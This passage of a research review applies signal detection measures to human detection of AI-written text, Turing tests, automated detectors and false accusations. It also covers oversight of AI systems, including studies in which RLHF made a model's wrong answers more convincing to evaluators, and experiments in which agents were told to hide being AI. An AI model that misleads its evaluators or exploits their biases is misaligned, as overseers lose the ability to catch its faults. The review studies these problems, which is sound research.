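In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled* (2019), crowd workers gave over 70% of their "definitely" votes to "human", although half the texts were AI-generated. The researchers then used a different group of raters, who split their "definitely" votes almost evenly and were over 70% correct on the longest excerpts. Later papers describe this second group as trained, but because the two groups were made up of different people, comparing them cannot isolate the effect of training.

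Clark, August and colleagues tested training more directly in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021). They had 390 untrained crowd workers each judge five stories, news articles or recipes written by humans or GPT-3. Another 1,170 workers first received one of three short trainings. The first added advice to the instructions, such as looking for repetition and false statements and not relying on grammar. The second gave three practice texts, each followed by the right answer and an explanation. The third showed each practice text beside one from the opposite source.

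The paper reports the hit rate and the share of all answers that were "human". Half the texts were AI-generated, so the false-alarm rate can be calculated from these two figures. The table shows averages across the three genres.

| Training | H | F | d′ | c | "Definitely" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 50% |
| Instructions | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 49% |
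| Practice texts | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 65% |
| Practice pairs | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 53% |

Practice with single texts and practice with pairs both raised the hit rate from 0.36 to 0.50. With pairs, false alarms also rose by 10 percentage points, so most of the extra hits came from a greater willingness to answer "AI". With single texts, false alarms rose by only 4 points and d′ increased more, but the difference in d′ between the two kinds of practice could be due to chance.

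Only the practice texts reliably raised accuracy, and only to 55%. The resulting d′ of 0.27 is lower than the roughly 0.42 that untrained workers achieved on text from the older GPT-2. The training also changed what people paid attention to. In samples of their comments, the share about content doubled to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%.

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* still cited the 55% in September 2026 as evidence that training does not close the gap. The training used only three practice texts, which is weak support for such a broad conclusion. The untrained workers also came from an earlier round of the experiment, so Clark and colleagues did not randomly assign workers to training.

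### The "Real or Fake Text" game

*Real or Fake Text?* (Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues, 2022) examines longer practice through a game at the University of Pennsylvania. Players see a ten-sentence passage one sentence at a time. It begins with human writing and usually switches to text by a language model, in most cases a version of GPT-2. Players stop when they think the switch has happened, and the game reveals who wrote each sentence. They earn five points for stopping at the first generated sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they are late, and nothing for stopping early.

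In 21,646 rounds, players found the exact boundary 23.4% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance. The players came from two sections of a course on artificial intelligence. One section received fixed course credit for half an hour of play and did not improve with practice (the correlation between rounds played and score was −0.06). The other received a detailed guide to recognising generated text and credit in proportion to its points, and it improved (a correlation of 0.42).

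Dugan and colleagues conclude that people can learn to detect generated text. But the scoring also rewards a change of criterion, because stopping late earns some points and stopping early earns none. If the switch is equally likely at every position, a player who ignores the text and always stops at the third sentence averages 0.9 points a round. One who always stops at the sixth averages 1.5, the most any strategy can earn without using the text. Players actually averaged 2.08, so they did use the text, but the second section may have improved partly by learning to wait. The sentence-by-sentence answers could separate the two explanations, since they can be used to calculate separate flagging rates for human and generated sentences.

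It is also unclear whether the guide or the incentive mattered more. Players who said they had read the guide scored higher, but keen players are more likely to read guides. In an additional round, in which GPT-3 wrote most of the continuations, average scores ranged from 1.4 to 2.1 across genres and settings. Scores for GPT-3 and GPT-2 did not differ reliably.

### English instructors judging student essays

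*ArguGPT* (2023) included text from GPT-3.5. Its 43 participants, who taught English at Chinese universities, judged five AI essays and five by learners of English. They then saw the correct answers, wrote down what they had noticed about the AI essays, and judged ten more.

The raters' hit rate rose from 0.48 to 0.56 and their false-alarm rate fell from 0.25 to 0.20. This raises d′ from 0.63 to 0.97 and barely changes c, which falls from 0.37 to 0.34. These changes are consistent with a gain in sensitivity, but there was no control group, and if the judgements are independent, the 95% interval for the gain in d′ runs from about zero to 0.7.

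The instructors recognised 63% of GPT-3.5's essays but only 37% of those by GPT-2, the oldest model. Like Fleckenstein and colleagues' experienced teachers, they seem to have taken clumsy writing as a sign that a student wrote the essay, which made newer models' better-written text easier to recognise as AI-generated.

### Feedback on Czech texts

In *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised experiment on feedback with 254 native speakers of Czech. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of human texts, including fiction, blogs and transcribed speech, and had it continue each one. They then paired about 100 words of each continuation with a passage of similar length from the original, which gave 672 pairs on matching topics.

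Each participant judged 17 randomly chosen pairs, plus three that tested attention. They said which text was easier to read and which one a person had written, and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. One group learned the right answer after every pair, and the other saw only its overall result at the end. Nobody received advice about what to look for.

| | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
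| Correct | 55.4% | 65.1% |
| d′ | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| Average confidence | 4.3 | 4.2 |
| Change in the odds of being right with each trial | −1% (not significant) | +5% |
| Change in those odds with each point of confidence | −13% | +9% (not significant) |
| Increase in those odds when the human text seemed easier to read | 7.9 times | 3.4 times |

Feedback raised sensitivity. The task was forced-choice, so greater suspicion of AI cannot explain this result, and the experiment cannot show how feedback would affect the criterion when people judge single texts.

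The averages understate how much people had learned by the end because they include the first few trials. If the odds of a correct answer rose steadily, the feedback group improved from roughly 55% correct at the start to 75% at the end, or from a d′ of about 0.2 to about 0.9. The actual curve is much more irregular, but the feedback group was consistently ahead in the second half.

Practice without feedback had no detectable effect here, and Kalashnikova and colleagues found only a negligible learning effect of 0.1–0.2%. Feedback does not always help; it had no effect in Jakesch and colleagues' experiments.

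Some of the improvement probably came from people learning that they had been mistaking signs of human writing for signs of AI writing, or the reverse. Several participants without feedback were consistently wrong, and no such group appeared among those with feedback. Someone who is right about 30% of pairs could reach 70% by reversing every answer, without noticing anything new in the texts.

Participants tended to assume that the text they found easier to read was written by a human, which is wrong whenever the AI writes more clearly. Feedback considerably weakened this assumption but did not eliminate it.

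Participants without feedback also seem to have expected a certain style from AI. They did better when the AI text was more formal and static than the human one, with more nouns and fewer verbs, and when it was more cohesive or covered more topics. Milička and colleagues conclude that people with feedback stopped relying on these stereotypes, because these four effects were not significant in that group. The evidence for this is weaker than for readability, since the effect of formality was almost as large with feedback (−0.28) as without it (−0.33), and none of the four effects differs reliably between the groups.

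### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is easiest to check when people state their confidence as a probability. If someone is calibrated, 80% of the answers that they give with 80% confidence are right. In the equal-variance model with equal numbers of human and AI texts, an impression at a distance x from the neutral point should produce a confidence of

P(AI) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d′x)).

A text that gives an impression two standard deviations towards "AI" has an 88% chance of being AI-generated if d′ is 1, but only a 60% chance if d′ is 0.2. Readers who overestimate their own sensitivity will therefore be overconfident, especially about the texts that make the strongest impression on them. If d′ is −0.5, because the reader interprets cues backwards, the chance is only 27%, and the stronger the reader's impression, the more often it is wrong.

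The Czech experiment shows the same pattern. People who received no feedback were less accurate the more confident they were, and at the highest confidence level they were right less than half the time. Those who received feedback were much more accurate at that level. The relation between confidence and accuracy differs clearly between the two groups, although the positive trend in the feedback group is not significant on its own.

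Feedback made people more accurate when they felt sure. This was not simply because they became less confident, since average confidence was almost the same in both groups. Their absolute calibration is unknown, because a 5 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any particular probability.

Training can also make calibration worse. Clark and colleagues' practice texts raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points and the share of "definitely" answers by 14 percentage points. Untrained workers were right half the time but already chose "definitely" for half the texts, which suggests they were not too hesitant before training. To tell whether the extra confidence was justified, researchers would need the accuracy of the "definitely" answers before and after training.

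### Intelligence analysts and AI images

In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) report changes in both d′ and c. The study used images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to text, but the same analysis applies.

Thirty-two analysts employed by the US government judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute training session, and then judged 40 more. The session covered visible flaws such as impossible hands, waxy skin and inconsistent shadows. It used 50 AI-generated images and only seven real ones. The test images were split equally into sets A and B. Some analysts saw A before the training and B after it, and the others did the reverse.

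Kamali and colleagues' headline result is a gain of 9 percentage points in accuracy, driven by a gain of 14.2 points on real images. Both figures are differences between two groups' improvements, so neither measures the effect of training. Let τ be the training effect, and let image set A be easier than set B by δ. Analysts who started with A then improve by τ − δ, and those who started with B improve by τ + δ. The average of the two changes is τ, and the difference is 2δ. Accuracy rose by 1 point in one group and by 10 in the other, so the training effect is about 5.5 points, and the 9-point difference mostly shows that one set of images was easier.

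With the same correction, accuracy averaged over the two orders rose by about 8 points on AI images and 3 on real ones. Kellogg Insight's *To Spot AI Fakes, a Little Training Goes a Long Way* (2026), however, repeats the claim that the analysts improved mostly on real images.

The signal detection analysis avoids this problem because it averages over the two orders. In that analysis, d′ rose by 0.36 (p = 0.003) and c fell by 0.12 (p = 0.23). The levels before and after training can be calculated from the published regression, though the resulting changes differ slightly because its coefficients are rounded. The last two rows show what would have happened if only d′ or only c had changed.

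| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.78 | 0.36 | 1.11 | −0.20 |
| After training | 0.86 | 0.33 | 1.50 | −0.31 |
| Only d′ changes | 0.83 | 0.29 | 1.50 | −0.20 |
| Only c changes | 0.81 | 0.40 | 1.11 | −0.31 |

The analysts already tended to answer "AI" before the session, and did so slightly more afterwards. This shift in criterion alone would have raised their false-alarm rate, but the rate fell slightly, so their sensitivity must have risen. Without the shift, the rate would have fallen to 29% instead of 33%.

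Training on 50 AI images and seven real ones could have led the analysts to expect mostly AI images. If they had used those proportions as the base rate and considered both errors equally serious, their best c after training would have been ln(7/50)/1.5, or −1.31, which is far from their actual c. The trainer warned them against relying too much on any single cue, and chose real images with compression and focus problems to show that a flaw does not prove an image is fake. The 95% interval for the change in c runs from about −0.3 to 0.1, so a moderate shift remains possible.

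Other image training has reduced accuracy on real images more. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which training improved accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 points and reduced it on real faces by 5. Matthew Groh, who trained the analysts, told Kellogg Insight that such results risk "leading everyone to think everything's fake". A gain of nearly 20 points with a loss of 5 also means that sensitivity rose, unless false alarms were very rare before training. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the base rate and on how harmful each type of error is.

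All 32 analysts received the training, so some of their gain could have come from practice on the first 40 images. Participants in the Czech experiment did not improve without feedback, which makes this less likely, but that experiment used text rather than images.

### Whether gains survive a new model

None of these experiments retested people weeks later or on a model released after the training. The Czech participants were trained and tested in one sitting, on text from one version of GPT-4o with a single prompt. Some of what they learned may apply only to that model's Czech.

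The weighted-sum model shows how a real gain from training can disappear when the language model changes. Suppose readers can use two independent cues. The old model's texts differ from human ones by one standard deviation, but only on the first cue. The new model's texts differ by the same amount, but only on the second cue. An untrained reader who weights both cues equally has a d′ of 0.71 for either model. Perfect training on the old model teaches the reader to ignore the second cue, which raises d′ to 1 for the old model and lowers it to 0 for the new one. One of Russell and colleagues' experts failed in a similar way on o1-pro's articles.

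A better experiment would randomly assign readers to training or to a control group that judges the same practice texts without feedback. This would separate the effect of training from that of practice. A second control group could receive only a warning that AI text is common, which would show how much a shift in criterion alone changes the measured d′. Half of the practice texts should be human and half AI-generated. In the test, readers should judge one text at a time and state their confidence as a probability, so that the test measures sensitivity, criterion and calibration.

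Some weeks later, all the groups would return to judge new texts from the old model and from one released in the meantime, each with matching human texts. The control groups have to return too, because the new texts may be harder for everyone. Suppose the trained readers' d′ falls from 1.0 on the old model to 0.6 on the new one. If the untrained readers' d′ falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the advantage from training is still 0.5, but if theirs stays at 0.5, the advantage shrinks to 0.1.

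Such an experiment would need about 50 readers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain as large as the analysts', if each reader judges 20 texts of each kind and true skill varies as much as it did among Chein and colleagues' participants. It would also need many different texts from each model.

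## Judgements in conversation, in markets and in institutions

Participants in most laboratory experiments know that AI wrote some of the texts, often exactly half, and they judge fixed passages. In everyday life, people seldom know how common AI text is, they can question a chat partner, and writers may hide their use of AI. Someone can also lose a sale or a degree because of a wrong judgement.

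### Undisclosed AI teammates

Yan and colleagues ran ten-minute text chats in groups of three people, two people and an AI agent, or one person and two agents. Each group ranked objects salvaged from a plane crash by their survival value, debated whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or invented a film plot. The researchers instructed the agents to write casually in at most 20 words, make some spelling mistakes and deflect any question about being an AI. Each agent checked the chat roughly every 25 seconds and replied about half the time.

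The first hint that a teammate might be an AI came in the questionnaire afterwards.

| Task | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film plot | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Self-driving car | 0.29 | 0.29 | −0.02 | 0.55 |
| Survival ranking | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

The 95% interval for d′ includes zero in every task. But each interval is about half a unit wide, so d′ for the film plot could still be 0.40, the average among Chein and colleagues' readers.

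These values of c are based on counting "not sure" as "human". Even without those answers, the overall c is 0.37, well above the roughly 0.1 typical when people know they are looking for AI. The lack of a warning probably explains much of this lean towards "human", although the studies differ in other ways too. The lean may be stronger in an ordinary chat, because nobody asks people whether their partner is AI. Once asked, participants called more than a quarter of their human teammates AI.

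Participants also misread conversational wording. They were less likely to suspect teammates who used more of it, but in the mixed groups it was a strong sign of an AI once the analysis accounted for other features. The agents had been told to write casually. Participants clearly noticed whether an agent was supportive or argumentative, but this made no difference to detection.

Neither AI literacy nor personality predicted individual d′. The correlation with AI literacy was 0.075 among 349 people (95% interval −0.03 to 0.18), and no personality trait had a correlation stronger than 0.073. These results are weak evidence that such traits don't matter, because a d′ based on two judgements is mostly noise. If true skill varied as much as it did among Chein and colleagues' readers, a true correlation of 0.3 with AI literacy would appear as only about 0.08. Yan and colleagues also report an individual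 d′ for all 786 participants, including those whose teammates were both human or both AI. These participants have only one of the two rates needed to calculate d′, so their values can reflect only how readily they answered "AI".

### Turing tests with one partner and with two

In other experiments people know that they may be talking to a machine and can question it. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, gave each participant a five-minute chat with one partner. Participants judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. If a hit is judging GPT-4 to be a machine, the hit rate was 0.46 and the false-alarm rate 0.33, which gives a d′ of 0.34 and a c of 0.27. Participants therefore had some ability to tell the two apart, although the 54% looks like chance on its own. With a single partner, 50% is not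 a meaningful pass mark, because a judge who called every partner human would pass every machine.

The design that Alan Turing proposed in 1950 avoids this problem. An interrogator chats by text with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran 1,023 games of up to five minutes with undergraduates and people recruited online. They told some models only to convince the interrogator that they were human. They also gave others the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators were paying attention. A later experiment used 396 games of 15 minutes each.

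This is a forced-choice task, and the interrogator is right when they correctly identify the human. If they choose the AI instead in a share w of games, then d′ = √2 · z(1 − w).

| AI | Minutes | AI chosen as the human | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 | 73% | −0.86 |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 5 | 56% | −0.22 |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 5 | 38% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 | 35% | 0.53 |
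| ELIZA | 5 | 23% | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 5 | 22% | 1.11 |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 | 59% | −0.33 |
| Llama 3.1, persona | 15 | 56% | −0.20 |
| ELIZA | 15 | 17% | 1.36 |

Interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of games. A general tendency to believe that partners are human cannot explain this, because exactly one of the two partners in each game was human. Interrogators must have detected a real difference between the partners and mistaken it for a sign that GPT-4.5 was the human.

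So GPT-4.5 with a persona was not indistinguishable from people. Jones and Bergen acknowledge this and explain that interrogators compare each partner with their own idea of how humans and machines behave, and an AI can match their idea of a human better than a real person does. The persona prompt lowered d′ for GPT-4.5 by about 1.4 without any change in the model or the interrogators. Nobody gave the human partners a role to play, and Jones and Bergen suggest that people told to act as a slang-using 19-year-old might have done equally well.

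The evidence that Llama 3.1 passed is weaker. A model passed if interrogators were not significantly better than chance at identifying the human. Among undergraduates, Llama with a persona was chosen as the human in 45% of 108 games, a d′ of 0.16 (95% interval about −0.2 to 0.5). ELIZA's results show that the experiment could detect a d′ of 1, but it could easily have missed a d′ of 0.3.

Being able to ask questions helped less than one might expect. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the five-minute games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they typed something bizarre or tried to override the model's instructions, but few did so, and those who did may have been more skilled anyway. The 15-minute games had nearly three times as many messages, but interrogators failed to identify the models with personas in those games too.

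### Writers who expect a detector

Writers can also change their text when they expect someone to check it. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people with access to a chatbot wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work. Twelve saw a warning that an AI detection tool would analyse their submission, and nine did not. Then 251 judges saw 1,999 pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time.

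The 54% result measures only how human the texts seemed, and corresponds to an advantage of about 0.15 standard deviations for the warned writers. It is not an accuracy, because both writers had the same chatbot and most submissions in both groups contained long stretches copied almost word for word from its replies. Without separate human and AI classes, the experiment has no hit rate, false-alarm rate or d′.

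Even that advantage is uncertain. Tabach reports a p-value of 0.0002, but the test treats all 1,999 choices as independent when they concern only 41 texts. The share of choices each text won varied widely, from 30% to 62% for unwarned writers and from 31% to 77% for warned ones. A rough calculation from these ranges gives a p-value between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on how similar two texts by the same writer are.

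One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose this person's two texts 72% and 76% of the time. Without those texts, the warned writers' share falls to 52%, and the p-value rises to about 0.07 even if every choice is treated as independent. Judges may have recognised one person's unaided writing, and there is little sign that the warning made AI-assisted text more convincing. A third group writing without a chatbot would have supplied the human-written texts that the study lacked, and Tabach could then have measured whether a warning lowers d′.

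### Accusations in book reviews

Amazon reviews show when readers raise the question of AI authorship unprompted. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* analyses 863 one- to three-star reviews of bestselling books in eight categories, collected in February and March 2026. A language model flagged 38 of them (4.4%) as accusing the book of being AI-generated. The rate was 35% (13 of 37 reviews) for books about generative AI and below 6% in every other category.

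Two of the flagged reviews turned out to make no such accusation. The other 36 gave these main reasons:

| Main reason | Reviews |
|---|---|
| Style of the prose | 8 |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 |
| No evidence given | 7 |
| Poor writing | 4 |
| Visible AI output, such as odd images | 4 |
| An author who seems not to exist | 3 |
| Factual errors | 2 |
| Unlike the author's other work | 1 |

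Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13% of those for books in the three AI categories also blamed AI, compared with 4% of those for books on gardening, history and self-help. Some reviewers took bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas Russell and colleagues' experts associated AI with flawless grammar.

None of this shows how often the reviewers were right, because nobody knows which books AI wrote. If π is the share of reviews that concern AI-written books, then

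share of reviews with an accusation = πH + (1 − π)F.

The accusation rate alone cannot determine the share of books written by AI, the reviewers' hit rate and their false-alarm rate. Suppose reviewers accuse half of the AI-written books and 1% of the human ones, which gives a d′ of 2.33. They would produce roughly the observed rates if AI wrote 70% of the generative AI books and 10% of the gardening books. But reviewers with a d′ of zero would produce the same rates if they made accusations about books on AI more often. Reviews that don't mention AI are also ambiguous, because the reviewer may never have considered whether AI wrote the book or may not have cared.

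Older books can be used to estimate the false-alarm rate, because they cannot contain text from ChatGPT. The study reports two accusations against books from 2018 and 2019, both in the AI categories. Its category totals imply that about 223 of the 863 reviews concern books published before 2023, so the false-alarm rate for those books is around 1%. The rate may be higher for recent human-written books, whose readers have more reason to suspect AI. The hit rate is unknown because the sample includes no books known to be AI-generated.

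Automatic detectors could not reliably fill that gap. The study cites research on literary prose in which leading detectors flagged 97% of text generated from ordinary prompts but only 3% of text from a model trained further on one author's books.

### Policy caps for automatic detectors

A detector gives each text a score, and whoever uses it must choose the cut-off for calling a text "AI". Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose setting this cut-off with a "policy cap". An institution states the highest false-alarm rate it will tolerate, then adjusts the cut-off until the detector stays within that rate on a sample of human texts. Detectors with different scoring scales can then be compared by their miss rates at the same false-alarm rate.

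The cap sets the cut-off by its distance from the middle of the human curve. In the equal-variance model, a cap of x gives a hit rate of

H = Φ(d′ + z(x)).

Unlike the formula for the best criterion, this requires no estimate of the base rate or of the cost of a miss.

Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors and RoBERTa, an older open-source one, on 1,992 human passages and matching passages from each of four models. The table shows the share of Claude Opus 4's passages that each detector missed.

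| Cap on false alarms | Pangram | OriginalityAI | GPTZero | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.4% | 23.0% | 100% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 2.9% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 2.9% | 96.8% |

GPTZero failed suddenly because of its scores. Its false-alarm rate was 0.71% at every cut-off between 0.1 and 0.9, and in this test it could meet the 0.5% cap only by flagging nothing.

Jabarian and Imas also report results for a false-alarm cap of 0.01%, but their sample is too small to test it. Even one false alarm among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%, and Pangram made one. They set the cut-offs on the same passages they used to measure the misses, which makes the results somewhat optimistic.

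A cap on false alarms protects human writers even when AI text changes. After a commercial "humanizer" had rewritten the AI passages, GPTZero missed between 26% and 77% of them, depending on the genre and model, while Pangram missed at most 5%. Rewriting shifts only the AI curve, so it increases misses without increasing false alarms. The same applies to AI models newer than the four tested. The cap can fail when human texts differ from those used to set the cut-off. Jabarian and Imas used reviews, blogs, news, novels and résumés, and a cut-off that meets a 1% cap on those may not meet it on essays by people writing in a second language.

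### Who bears the false alarms

A teacher or editor who judges text by reading it also has a cut-off, but seldom knows its false-alarm rate. *LLM or Human?* describes a PhD student whom the University of Minnesota expelled in early 2025 after faculty reviewers judged that parts of his exam answers resembled ChatGPT's in style and structure. He said he had used AI only to check grammar. To estimate how often the same procedure would condemn an innocent student, we would need the reviewers' verdicts on comparable answers known to be human.

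The university teachers in *DEDICAITE* mistook 28% of students' texts for AI, although they might be more careful if a real accusation depended on the answer. With their d′ of 0.78, they would catch only about 6% of AI texts if they had to limit that error to 1% of human texts. Russell and colleagues' experts, with a d′ of 3.29, would catch 83% under the same limit.

Even with a cap on a detector's false positive rate, some human writers are falsely accused. Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays with a detector that catches 99% of AI texts and wrongly flags 0.5% of human texts, the most its cap allows. If 5% of the essays are AI-generated, the detector flags 495 of those and about 48 human-written ones, so about 9% of the flagged essays are human-written. If only 1% are AI-generated, it flags 99 of those and about 50 human-written ones, and the share rises to a third.

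Repeated checks increase the risk of a false accusation. With a 1% cap on false alarms and independent errors, an honest student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of being falsely accused at least once. The risk also varies between groups, because the cap limits only the average rate. If one group's writing lies a standard deviation closer to the AI curve than the writing used to set the cut-off, its false-alarm rate is 9% instead of 1%. The institution chooses the cap, but the accused writers have to defend themselves, and an author accused in an Amazon review may be unable to prove that they wrote the book.

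## What the findings mean for human oversight of advanced models

Someone who oversees an AI system has to decide whether an answer is wrong, a program has a bug or a recommendation would harm someone. They rarely need to decide whether a machine wrote the text, since it usually did. The two judgements rely on different evidence, so the d′ values for authorship do not predict how well people catch faults. For example, a surgeon who cannot recognise ChatGPT's prose may still notice that it recommends the wrong operation.

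Signal detection analysis also applies to oversight, because overseers have a sensitivity and a criterion too. From here on, the signal is a faulty output. H is the share of faulty outputs that the overseer rejects, and F is the share of sound outputs they reject. A positive c now means that the overseer leans towards accepting outputs.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight reduces risk only if people reliably detect errors, in which they include unfair as well as inaccurate outputs. Features of the task, the system and the overseer can affect both the overseer's sensitivity and response bias.

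Unfairness complicates the analysis because someone must choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count hits and false alarms. Suppose two standards disagree about a fifth of the decisions that each calls unfair and a fifth of those that each calls fair. An overseer who applies one standard perfectly but is scored against the other has an H of 0.80 and an F of 0.20, for a d′ of only 1.68. The apparent errors come from a disagreement about values, so training the overseer to look more carefully would not remove them.

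Changes to an AI system can alter the criterion without altering the overall score. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares systems that recommend an answer with systems that present evidence on competing hypotheses. It argues that when people use the second kind, their errors mainly reflect their personal thresholds for accepting evidence. Two interfaces can therefore produce equal accuracy but very different numbers of missed faults, as Ann and Ben did in the invented example.

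### Wrong answers after training on human feedback

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those judgements, and the first model then learns to produce outputs with high predicted scores. If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training may make the model's wrong answers more convincing.

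*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the first, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to check each answer against the passage. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

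The share of wrong outputs that evaluators approved rose from 47% to 70% for question answering with a general reward model, from 41% to 65% with a reward model built for the task, and from 30% to 48% for programs. These are miss rates, or 1 − H. Wen and colleagues do not report F, but it follows from the evaluators' overall error rate and the share of outputs that were correct, p:

error rate = (1 − p)(1 − H) + pF.

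About half of the answers and 35% of the programs were correct, and RLHF hardly changed this.

| Task | RLHF | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward | Before | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Questions, general reward | After | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | Before | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| Questions, task-specific reward | After | 0.35 | 0.52 | −0.44 | 0.17 |
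| Programs | Before | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.07 |
| Programs | After | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The values are approximate because Wen and colleagues calculated the miss rates only for questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Using the reported rise in approval instead gives a c of about 0.40 in the second row but leaves d′ almost the same. Wen and colleagues also counted "unsure" as disagreement with the model, which lowers c.

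Sensitivity (d′) fell in all three cases. With the task-specific reward, half the answers were correct and evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all the answers, so they rejected correct answers more often than wrong ones. A greater willingness to accept answers cannot produce this pattern. However, with only 250 questions, the true d′ could be close to zero.

Evaluators rejected at least as many correct programs after RLHF as before, so they had not simply become more trusting. The faulty programs had come to look more like correct ones, much as the AI-generated dating and Airbnb profiles looked more human after Jakesch and colleagues selected for that quality. Some faulty programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, and they were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complex structure. In the question task, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and argued for wrong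 answers more consistently.

### Whether ordinary training has this effect

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment and found serious problems with the training. The code cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained, and the reward model did not see the passages. The model being trained could therefore seldom learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to make its answers sound convincing.

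The researchers repeated the training with the general reward, a newer model and full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, but the model still did not gain reward while losing accuracy. The missing text alone therefore does not explain the original result.

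Members of Wen's team defend the design in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They point out that popular training software often truncates text and that real evaluators cannot check long documents in a short time. The second point is a good reason to study evaluators with limited information, but it is a weaker defence of a paper that presented its training as standard without mentioning that the model could not see most of the passage.

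Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation, the task-specific training or the programming experiment. Their critique does not undermine the evaluators' judgements, which show that people's sensitivity can collapse when training rewards a model for seeming right. Wen and colleagues' comparison supports this reading, since training on true correctness raised approval of wrong outputs much less. It is still unclear how often this loss of sensitivity occurs in ordinary training.

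### Labels, tone and displays of rigour

Features unrelated to an answer's correctness can also affect how an overseer judges it. Fabio, Rantuccio and Bruno (2026), in *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task*, gave 103 people 30 answers to short problems and asked whether each answer was correct. The researchers had written all the answers but labelled half of them "ChatGPT" and half "Computer". Twenty answers were to problems with a tempting wrong solution. For example, when told that a bat and a ball cost €1.10 together and that the bat costs €1 more than the ball, many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

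People accepted 68.0% of the answers labelled "ChatGPT" and 63.4% of those labelled "Computer". The table covers only the tempting problems, with the results converted so that a wrong answer is the signal.

| Label | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.46 | 0.49 | −0.08 | 0.05 |
| Computer | 0.50 | 0.53 | −0.07 | −0.03 |

The label made no detectable difference to sensitivity, which was near zero in both cases. The ChatGPT label moved c slightly towards acceptance, but the 95% interval for the difference, from −0.01 to 0.18, includes zero. The label had its clearest effect on ten easy sums, where greater acceptance was right because all the answers were correct.

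The average d′ was near zero, but individual d′ values varied more than they would if everyone had been guessing. With five correct and five wrong answers per label, guessing would give a standard deviation of about 0.76, and the actual figures were 0.99 and 1.13. Individual c values varied no more than guessing would predict. The most likely explanation is that some participants solved the problems while others accepted the tempting wrong answer and rejected the right one. If so, the choice of overseer could matter far more than the choice of label.

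An assertive tone can also make overseers think an output is more accurate than it is. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models answer the same requests in assertive and hesitant styles. Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found in their own careful checks, and the gap was largest for assertive answers. Hesitant answers contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, yet the workers reported more. The published totals cannot separate the effects of tone on d′ and c, because the share of outputs that people flag combines hits and false alarms.

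A model can also show its working. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studies language models that oversee other models' recommendations, using planted errors to calculate d′ and c. A longer record of checks and reasoning steps might make errors harder to see, which would lower d′. Or it might make the overseer more willing to reject both sound and flawed work, which would shift c. The paper's subtitle says the effect is on the criterion, c. If so, changing the record's length would change how much the overseer rejects, but not how well it distinguishes flawed work from sound work. People may react differently from these models.

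### Taking advice and judging independently

In many workplaces, an AI system recommends a decision and a person accepts or overrides it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared this arrangement with one in which a person and an AI system judge each case without seeing the other's answer. If they disagree, a second person decides, also without seeing the AI's answer.

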